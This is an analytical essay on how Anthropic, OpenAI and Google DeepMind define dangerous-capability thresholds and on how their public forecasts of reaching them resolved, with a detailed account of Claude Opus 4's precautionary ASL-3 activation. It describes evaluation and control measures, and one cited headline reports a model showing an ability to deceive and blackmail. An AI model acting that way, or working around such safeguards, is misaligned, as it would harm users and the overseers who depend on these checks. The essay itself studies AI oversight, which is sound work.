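# AI developers' forecasts of reaching their own safety thresholds, and how those forecasts turned out

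## What are safety thresholds, and what does it mean to forecast one?

A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The capability is usually something a model could help a person do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. It can also be something a model could do by itself, such as AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

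A self-forecast is a developer's public statement that its own future models will, or may, reach one of these thresholds. Forecasting helps because strong safeguards take time to build and test, and a company that starts only after a finished model has crossed a threshold must hold that model back until the safeguards are ready. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI therefore begins work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding.

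### From capability to safeguard

A developer first defines the threshold by working out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe: who the attacker would be, what that person cannot do today, and which of those gaps a model could fill. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The resulting definition describes an effect in the world, such as a person with an ordinary science degree getting much closer to a weapon, and does not include a test score.

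Nobody can safely run that experiment, so developers measure stand-ins. In biology, they ask models about laboratory work that has gone wrong, have experts try to get dangerous help from them, and run trials in which volunteers attempt harmless proxy tasks. The trials measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance compared with other available tools. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with a preset "indicative threshold", and slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies. Anthropic runs its full set of tests when a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines this as either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Both companies test versions of the model that rarely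 refuse requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

Someone then has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI bases this finding on test results and also on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two careful people could therefore look at the same scores and disagree.

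If a model has reached a threshold, the developer applies two broad kinds of safeguards. Some make misuse harder, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because a thief could remove the protections against misuse.

### The three systems in 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for all the company's models when version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025. The stricter ASL-3 requires Anthropic to show that its protections withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that most attackers could not steal the model weights. It does not cover the state programmes most able to steal them. The thresholds that trigger these levels have separate names, such as CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and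 nuclear weapons.

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so its policy was to halt further development of any model that reached Critical.

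Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs, and sets lower alert thresholds for its "early warning evaluations". A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the CCL before the next assessment, but it has not necessarily reached it yet. The company then examines the model more closely and prepares a response plan. When it introduced the framework, the company said it would run these evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL (Google DeepMind, 2024).

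The table gives the lower threshold in each area. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0, which replaced version 2.0 on 22 September 2025, according to the version list in the company's *Frontier safety*.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CBRN-3: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | CBRN uplift level 1: gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale |
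| Cybersecurity | No threshold; continuing assessment of the risk | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Cyber uplift level 1: gives enough uplift "with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | AI R&D-4: can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | ML R&D acceleration level 1: has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

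These definitions are similar but not identical. In biology, Anthropic compares a would-be attacker who has the model with one who has the online resources of 2023, and assumes that both have funding and up to a year. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore, in principle, cross one company's threshold but not another's. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Anthropic deliberately set no cybersecurity threshold, reasoning that defenders might use the same capabilities and that stricter safeguards could therefore prove unnecessary.

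Anthropic and OpenAI also define higher thresholds. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers models that could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists perform at roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

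Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research, AI R&D-5, is reached when two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate happen in one. Anthropic estimated that over that period the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after the main training run added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year, so two years of progress is an increase of 35², which the company rounds to 1,000. OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is a model that can do the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks again in 2026.

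### Who decides

The company makes all of these findings itself. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who ensures that the company carries out the policy, then make the final decision. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the first results for that model, released in February 2025, were so hard to interpret that the two teams went through several rounds of argument. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on its policy, receive the reports but do not make the decision.

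At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It assigns the review of safeguards to "the appropriate governance function" without naming its members.

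Outside experts give advice, and some run their own tests, but the company that issues a self-forecast also makes the final decision on whether its model has reached the threshold. Even if that decision is correct, the outcome of a forecast can depend on the company's judgement as well as on what the model can do.

### Above the line, or not shown to be below it

Suppose a model correctly answers nine in ten expert-level questions about failed laboratory procedures. Its developer can no longer use the simplest argument that a novice couldn't make a weapon with the model's help. But the novice would still need materials, manual skill and a good deal of time, so the score doesn't show that they could make one. The developer therefore can't prove either that the model has the dangerous capability or that it lacks it.

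In this region, Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter safeguards. Showing with enough confidence that a model is below the threshold is called ruling out the threshold. According to a footnote in the policy, there may be a substantial period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule it out.

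OpenAI wrote no general rule of this kind into its framework. Its advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. In practice, OpenAI has also been cautious. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the product as High in biology, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A precautionary classification like this treats a model as having reached a threshold because nobody can rule out that it has.

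Ruling out a threshold tends to get harder as models improve, partly because developers often do it by showing that a model fails an easier test. To rule out both of its AI research thresholds, Anthropic needed to show only that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, the company has to assess it against the thresholds themselves. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing of AI R&D-4 that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

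### What the forecasts sound like

Developers rarely attach a number to a self-forecast, so readers have to judge its strength from the wording. The firmest common wording is "we expect". In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach its High threshold in biology. This commits OpenAI to predicting an outcome, but not to a particular model or date.

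"On the cusp" is a little weaker, because it means a model is close to a threshold without indicating how soon it will cross it. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, used the phrase about its models' ability to help novices create known biological threats. In the next sentence, OpenAI made an actual forecast, that it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI was then using an earlier version of its framework, which barred the release of any model still rated High after safeguards.

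In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic wrote that it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Both "substantial probability" and "may" are hedges, and one reader might take the statement to mean 30 per cent and another 70. Unlike OpenAI's statements, it specifies which model it covers. It forecasts a need for safeguards, and under Anthropic's rule a model can require ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it can do what CBRN-3 describes. The statement is therefore easier to fulfil than a forecast that the next model would have the capability.

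"Cannot rule out" is the weakest claim about capability. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" for Claude Opus 4. Strictly, this is an assessment of a model that Anthropic had already trained, not a forecast, and it has immediate consequences under the company's policy. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stricter standard applies both to models that reach a threshold and to those not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

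Forecasts and assessments are easy to confuse because they often appear side by side. In the card that carried the "substantial probability" warning, Anthropic also judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds". OpenAI's June post also placed its existing model o3 below High. An assessment can also be based on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a securities filing of November 2026, declared a threshold for AI research met because of what it expected from future models.

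### Resolution and lead time

A forecast's resolution is the event that settles whether it came true. For a self-forecast, this is normally the developer's published finding that a model has or has not reached the threshold. A forecast about "our next model" is easier to resolve than one about "the near future", because the developer will publish a finding when it releases the next model, while a forecast about "the near future" can come true at any time but has no date on which it fails. A precautionary classification also makes a forecast harder to resolve, because the developer applies the safeguards without having established that the model has the capability.

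Lead time is the number of days between a self-forecast and its resolution, so it depends on which statement is counted as the forecast. OpenAI's "near future" statement of 25 February 2025 and its "we expect" statement of 18 June concern the same threshold in substance. Whatever event resolves them, the lead time will be 113 days longer if counted from the earlier statement.

When the lead time is short, the developer may also already know something about the result. OpenAI runs its risk tests while a model is still in training, and Anthropic tested six successive snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company that announces what it expects of its "upcoming" models may therefore already have preliminary scores for one of them, and a statement that the public reads as a forecast may be closer to an early assessment.

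## What did developers expect in 2023 and 2024?

Before any model had reached a safety threshold, developers rarely predicted when one would, and their predictions were imprecise. In the first version of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic described the security and testing it would need for ASL-3 as constraints that "may become relevant in the next year or two". It placed its newest model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Experts who had tried to get dangerous help from Claude 2 sometimes received information that they could not easily find elsewhere, but the model was too unreliable to add much risk. Anthropic did not know how much larger a model would have to be before that changed, but it saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3.

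Anthropic released the next generation, Claude 3, in March 2024 and found no sign in its tests that the largest version, Opus, could cause catastrophic harm. The looser, two-year forecast did better, since Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, 611 days after the policy took effect. But "may" and "a real risk" both allow for the predicted event not happening, so the next-generation forecast wasn't exactly wrong and the two-year forecast deserves only modest credit.

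### A forecast built into the test schedule

Anthropic made a more precise prediction in its rules for when to test. The rules relied on effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms.

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold "safety buffer", so that a model would trigger a test with about a sixth of the effective compute of a model that was actually dangerous.

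Suppose that Anthropic tests a model with 100 units of effective compute, and the model does not trigger the ASL-3 warning test but would with slightly more compute. If the buffer is sixfold, the dangerous level lies slightly above 600 units. The next test is due at 400 units, where the model triggers the warning, and Anthropic must then have ASL-3 security in place or pause training. The model is still at about two thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves some room for training to continue while staff run the tests. With an eightfold interval, the next test would have come at 800 units, after the model had passed the dangerous level. Each time a model did not trigger the warning, Anthropic was therefore implicitly forecasting that no model with less than six times as much effective compute would be dangerous.

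The margin left little time. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated, going from 100 units to 600 takes about six months, and from 400 to 600 about six weeks.

Nobody had measured the buffer. A company can't know that a test triggers at a sixth of the dangerous level without knowing where that level is, and Anthropic had no dangerous model to measure. The arithmetic also assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Eight months later, Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next one "unusually challenging" to anticipate. It hoped to eventually predict precisely how much more capable a next-generation model would be in a given area.

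Even if a model had triggered a test, the 2023 rules allowed Anthropic to decide after a thorough analysis that the test had been too conservative, write new ones, update the policy and continue training. That is reasonable if the test was a bad one, but it also meant the company could dismiss a warning as a false alarm based on its own analysis.

Anthropic also promised explicit forecasts. Before each training run, it would produce internal estimates of the coming model's capabilities, "including likelihood of the next ASL". These were for executives and the board, and Anthropic called them "not hard commitments". It did not promise to publish them.

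### The 30 per cent estimate for Claude 3 Opus

One set of numbers that did become public concerned elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model. In the Claude 3 model card of March 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that more time and research could improve elicitation on its autonomy and CBRN tasks, and said that its thresholds included extra margin for this reason. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, Opus made no meaningful progress without hints, but often wrote a script that was only a few corrections away from working when given detailed hints about how an exploit was structured.

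In May 2024, Anthropic published a longer evaluation report on Opus, adapted from one that its board had received before the release. "Given an additional three months of elicitation improvements and no additional pretraining", Anthropic's teams had "informally estimated" a "roughly 30% chance that the model passes our current ARA Yellow Line". They also estimated a 30 per cent chance that Opus would pass at least one CBRN yellow line, and a 5 per cent chance for cybersecurity.

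ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to acquire resources and keep running without human help. A yellow line is an easier test that gives warning before a model reaches a "red line", the capability that requires ASL-3. A model that fails the yellow-line test should also lack the red-line capability. The 30 per cent was therefore the chance that Opus would pass the yellow-line test, and the chance that it had a capability requiring ASL-3 would have been lower.

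The autonomy line was 50 per cent success on a suite of five tasks. The sample tasks Anthropic listed in 2023 would each take an expert two to eight hours. They included adding a feature to a widely used piece of web software and fine-tuning an open model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10 per cent success rate much higher. The 2023 policy was unclear about what the 50 per cent score meant. The main text used it to define an ASL-3 model, but the appendix presented it as a conservative warning sign with the buffer built in.

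The chances were not small, even though passing a line would only have been a warning. Anthropic gave no combined figure, but its separate forecasts imply a chance of between 30 and 65 per cent that Opus would pass at least one of the lines. The low end assumes that the passes would all tend to happen together, and the high end that they would never coincide. If they were independent, the chance would be about 53 per cent. Opus was already on sale, and under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic learned that better elicitation would take a released model past the tests, it had to stop offering that model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

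The estimate specified a model, a test, a period and a probability, which is more than most later self-forecasts do, but it wasn't resolvable in practice. Testing it would have required spending three months improving elicitation on Opus, with no further pretraining, and then rerunning the same tests. Anthropic did re-test its most capable model every three months, but by late June 2024 that was no longer Opus, because it had released the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic does not appear to have published a rerun on Opus that would resolve the estimate. People could have disputed even a pass, because Anthropic had conceded that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a capability and simply training a model to have it.

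The evaluation report said the exact yellow lines in its tests would probably change by the next policy update. An Anthropic employee who contributed to the estimate later said their prediction was about the future lines, but colleagues might have been thinking of the current ones. If so, the 30 per cent estimate averages predictions about two different sets of lines.

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the autonomy threshold. The ability to do tasks of two to eight hours became a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not by itself require stricter safeguards. The company now believed that such capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". If Opus had passed after that date, the consequence would have been different from the one that applied when the teams made their estimate.

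### What changed in October 2024

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made forecasting one of four parts of a full assessment, with mapping the threats, running the tests and eliciting the model's best performance. Anthropic required its staff to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of testing. A footnote divided this into estimates of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round began.

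This is narrower than the 2023 promise to estimate the likelihood of the next ASL, and easier to check, because staff can run the same tasks again and compare the results with the forecast. Anthropic called both estimates open research questions and said it would aim to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". The policy required the company to publish summaries of its capability reports but did not specifically require it to publish the forecasts.

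Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer from the same version. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, because teams had been putting the frequency of testing ahead of its quality to meet the shorter interval.

By a rough calculation, the two changes together allowed a model to become nearly seven times as advanced as the last fully tested model before a full assessment fell due, which is more than the old buffer. The model could gain almost fourfold in effective compute and almost six months of improvements made after the main training run. At Anthropic's estimated factor of 3 a year, six months of those improvements multiply the gain by about 1.7. With a three-month limit, they would have multiplied it by about 1.3, for a total of about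 5.3, just inside the buffer.

Anthropic now had to argue, instead of relying on the fixed buffer, that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until ASL-3 measures were ready. I think this rule is more honest but harder to check, because a sixfold buffer can be shown to be wrong.

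Anthropic could also meet the new threshold for AI research with a forecast alone, because the required acceleration could be "observed or projected."

### Dario Amodei's dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more willing to name years than the company was in its documents. In a 12 April 2024 episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, he said that ASL-3 could easily happen in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028. In an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast published on 11 November 2024, he said that he would not be surprised if ASL-3 happened in 2025, that 2024 was still possible, and that he would be very surprised if it took until 2030.

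Both remarks about ASL-3 fit what happened, although the classification in May 2025 was precautionary. It came 405 days after the first remark and 192 days after the second, in the year that Amodei had treated as quite likely in November. The April remark was hard to get wrong, because it was only that the event could easily happen within a period of almost 21 months. The November remark about 2030 was the strongest claim, because it ruled something out, or nearly did.

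The ASL-4 range runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast is still open. When it was made, Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. In 2023, the company had written that it was too early to do so with any confidence, and had offered "an early guess" instead: AI as the primary source of national security risk in a major area, a model that could replicate and survive in the real world, or one that would massively boost a malicious AI programme. Later versions of its policy supplied thresholds. By version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic had moved its discussion of the levels to an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Anyone scoring the April remark at the end of 2028 will first have to decide which definition to use.

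### The first frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gave forecasting a larger formal role in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023. The company said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures. If it expected a model to reach High risk, measured without safeguards, it was to strengthen security before the model got there. It also planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

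In 2024, OpenAI published no forecasts of when its models would reach its High risk threshold. The system cards for GPT-4o and o1 rated each finished model in four risk areas but gave no date or probability for a later model reaching High. OpenAI may well have made such forecasts internally. In February 2025, fourteen months after promising to make forecasts, it said it expected models to reach High in biology in the "near future".

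Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was closer to Anthropic's first policy. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with early warning tests that left an adequate buffer below each critical capability level (CCL). It didn't specify how large an adequate buffer was or predict when its models would reach any CCL. Its only prediction about timing was that it would have the framework in place by early 2025, which it said should be well before the risks materialised.

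The table converts the three compute intervals into calendar time, using Anthropic's figure of 35-fold growth a year.

| Framework | Compute interval between tests | Time at 35-fold growth a year | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 2.3 months | No number |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 6 months | "Adequate", no number |

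Because Google DeepMind used a sixfold interval between evaluations, it needed a buffer of more than sixfold to get the protection that Anthropic was aiming for. It published no figure for a buffer, so outsiders could not tell whether it had one that large.

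## Did the model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet need ASL-3 safeguards?

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability that would require ASL-3, and it decided to use the stronger safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them.

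### The evidence behind the warning

Anthropic attributed the warning to its recent CBRN tests, which dealt almost entirely with biology. It relied on the American and British AI safety institutes for chemical weapons, and on a US government agency, which shares only general findings, for nuclear and radiological weapons.

The most direct evidence came from two controlled trials of uplift. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Outside participants averaged 24 per cent (±9) without the model and 50 per cent (±21) with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27 per cent (±9) and 57 per cent (±20). Average scores were therefore about 2.1 times as high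 with the model.

Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the added risk acceptable, and that five times or more would make it significant. The company had also decided in advance that an average score of 80 per cent would indicate ASL-3 capability. The results were below all three thresholds. One employee using the model scored 91 per cent, but nobody in either trial wrote a convincing plan without critical failures.

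These trials are a weak guide to the real world, as Anthropic acknowledged. Writing a plan does not test whether someone can get the materials, work competently in a laboratory or persist for months. The company still applied its real-world limits to the written exercise, to be conservative. It did not report group sizes with the scores. It ran the trials on an earlier snapshot of the model and did not repeat them on the final version, but it checked that the final version's automated test scores were in the same range.

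Specialists from Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found that it was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still made errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic concluded from their work that the model did not warrant ASL-3.

The automated tests were less reassuring, mainly because several could no longer rule out ASL-3 capability. On a long virology exercise with 13 subtasks, the model scored 69.7 per cent. A score below 50 per cent would have counted as evidence against ASL-3 capability and one above 80 per cent as evidence for it, so the result was inconclusive. On a set of virology questions with images, the model beat the human expert baseline. Anthropic judged that models now scored too high on LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge, for it to be useful, and stopped accepting it as grounds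 for ruling out the threshold. Only a set of 33 questions about biological weapons left a clear margin. The model did better than experts on 17, below the warning line of 27.

Few of these scores had risen much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as its predecessor in the uplift trial and on the virology and weapons questions, and only slightly better on LAB-Bench. Anthropic reported improvement "in all domains", including better advice on key steps and fewer mistakes in critical ones. But the published scores better support a forecast that the company would soon be unable to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold than a forecast that the next model would cross it. The wording of Anthropic's warning also fits the first forecast, since it was about needing safeguards.

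Dario Amodei made the stronger forecast a few weeks later, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He described an ASL-3 model as one that would let an unskilled person do things that today require something like a PhD in virology. Without safeguards, he said, such a model could increase the number of people able to do them from tens of thousands to tens of millions. "We may actually hit that this year," he added. This forecast was about capability, and its deadline was the end of 2025.

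### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports most of the same tests, with some changes. Each group in the new uplift trial had eight to ten people, all from outside the company, who were given up to two days for the task. The control group averaged 25 per cent (±13). The virology exercise now had two tasks, and the published scores reflect up to five attempts each, so they are not directly comparable with the 69.7 per cent from February.

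| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in uplift trial, with model | 80% indicates ASL-3 | 50% (±21) and 57% (±20) | 42% (±11) | 63% (±13) |
| Uplift over control group | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more significant | About 2.1 times, later regraded as 1.53 | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% evidence against, above 80% evidence for | 69.7% | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
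| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Expert questioning | No fixed line | Did not warrant ASL-3 | Some improvement, not enough to increase harms | "Substantially increased risk" in parts of the process |

The uplift from Opus 4 was still below 2.8 times, the level that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The control group averaged 25 per cent, so an uplift of 2.8 times would have required an average score of 70 per cent. People using Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. An uplift of five times was impossible, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's average.

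With such small groups, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95 per cent interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6 times for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 times for Sonnet 4, so only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8. If the ± figures are instead 95 per cent margins, the Sonnet 4 interval extends to about 3.0, and the trial alone could not rule out an uplift of 2.8 times for either model.

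Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above the 80 per cent threshold on one virology task and below it on the other. It matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench, but was no better than its predecessors on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people graded them by hand. In a new test of evading DNA synthesis companies' screening, no model completed the whole task. As in February, every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors.

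The expert questioning seems to have strongly influenced Anthropic's decision. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Deloitte's specialists found a substantial increase in risk in parts of the process, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. This evidence is harder to check than a score, but it covers long, realistic conversations that multiple-choice tests leave out.

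Anthropic had mostly chosen tests that could show a model was below a threshold. Showing that a model is above one is harder and usually takes trials with people. The tests didn't show that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic had little evidence from the harder kind of test that could have shown whether it was above. The company ruled out the next level, ASL-4, with confidence.

Under Deloitte's updated marking rubric, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 times, not 2.1. By that standard, the model was further from the limit than Anthropic believed when it issued its February warning, but the next model improved enough to make the warning look right anyway. These numbers depend heavily on the marking, since the change of rubric lowered the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more than the gap between Opus 4 and the limit.

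### How firm the finding was

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary" and "provisional". In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article about the release, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan also said that someone could try to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

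Some press coverage left out the uncertainty. Axios's *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic was classifying Opus 4 as "Level 3" on a four-point scale, meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". Under Anthropic's policy, though, the level describes the safeguards. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the company had found the capability in the model.

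### A decision made in advance

In its activation report, Anthropic says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet it decided to "preemptively implement enhanced protections for our next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It says it wanted the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, to be ready before a model might require them. It also wanted to start improving them early because it expected to need several attempts.

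Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 is poor evidence of what the model could do, because the company had already decided to release it under ASL-3 whether the test results were bad or unclear. Only a result clearly below the threshold might have changed the plan, and Anthropic had not promised that it would.

It is not clear how much Anthropic knew about Opus 4's test results when it made the decision. According to the activation report, it decided after the February launch, and Anthropic writes in its announcement that it did so "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4". Neither document gives a date. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4 throughout training, so it may have seen some of the results by then.

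Anthropic's documents also do not make clear whether its policy required ASL-3 for Opus 4 or merely allowed it. The policy requires the higher standard when the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, and lets the company adopt it voluntarily when it is not sure the model needs it. Anthropic described its choice as voluntary and proactive, but it had also found that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4, which appears to make the higher standard mandatory.

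The difference matters because Anthropic had forecast that the next model "may require" ASL-3 safeguards. If the policy required them, what Anthropic had warned about did happen. If the company chose them freely, the question was still open on release day, when Anthropic wrote that it was "still evaluating whether the ASL-3 Standard is truly necessary". I think the policy did require them, and that the open question was whether Opus 4 would still need them after more tests.

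Having the safeguards ready also made it easier for Anthropic to admit uncertainty. Perrigo reports that Claude's annualised revenue was more than $2 billion, and Kaplan said that the company did not want to affect customers. Without the safeguards, the same test results could have delayed Anthropic's most important model, which would have given the company a strong reason to look for evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A sceptic could say that having the safeguards made Anthropic accept the precautionary label too easily, but it may also have let the company judge borderline evidence more honestly.

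I think the test results would probably have led to ASL-3 even without the earlier decision. One virology score was above the threshold that counted as evidence of the capability, the uplift result was close enough to the limit that chance could explain the difference, and experienced testers reported a clear change. The rule required Anthropic to show that the model was safe, which would have been hard with these results. But nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company never had to make the decision without its safeguards in place.

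### Which model was "next"?

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, so release order does not show which of them the February warning was about. Sonnet 4 was the direct successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by name and place in the product range. It did not need ASL-3 safeguards, so if the warning was about Sonnet 4, it did not come true.

However, Opus 4 is the more natural choice. Safety thresholds concern the most dangerous model a company has built, and a reader wondering whether Anthropic would soon need stronger safeguards would look at its most capable model. The activation report supports this choice by referring to the "next, most advanced model", but Anthropic published that wording only on the day of the release, when it already knew which of the two models would get ASL-3.

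By May, Anthropic was also describing its forecast more loosely. In February it had written of a "substantial probability" concerning "our next model". In the May announcement, it recalled having acknowledged a "very real possibility" that "near future models" might warrant stronger measures. The later wording names no particular model, so Sonnet 4 could not have counted against it.

Sonnet 4 does provide one useful check, because Anthropic could have put both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution but separated them based on their test results. It had some reason to hesitate. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between 50 and 80 per cent, a range in which that exercise alone could not clear the model, and participants in the uplift trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change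 its conclusion. It based the decision on the evidence as a whole, including Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

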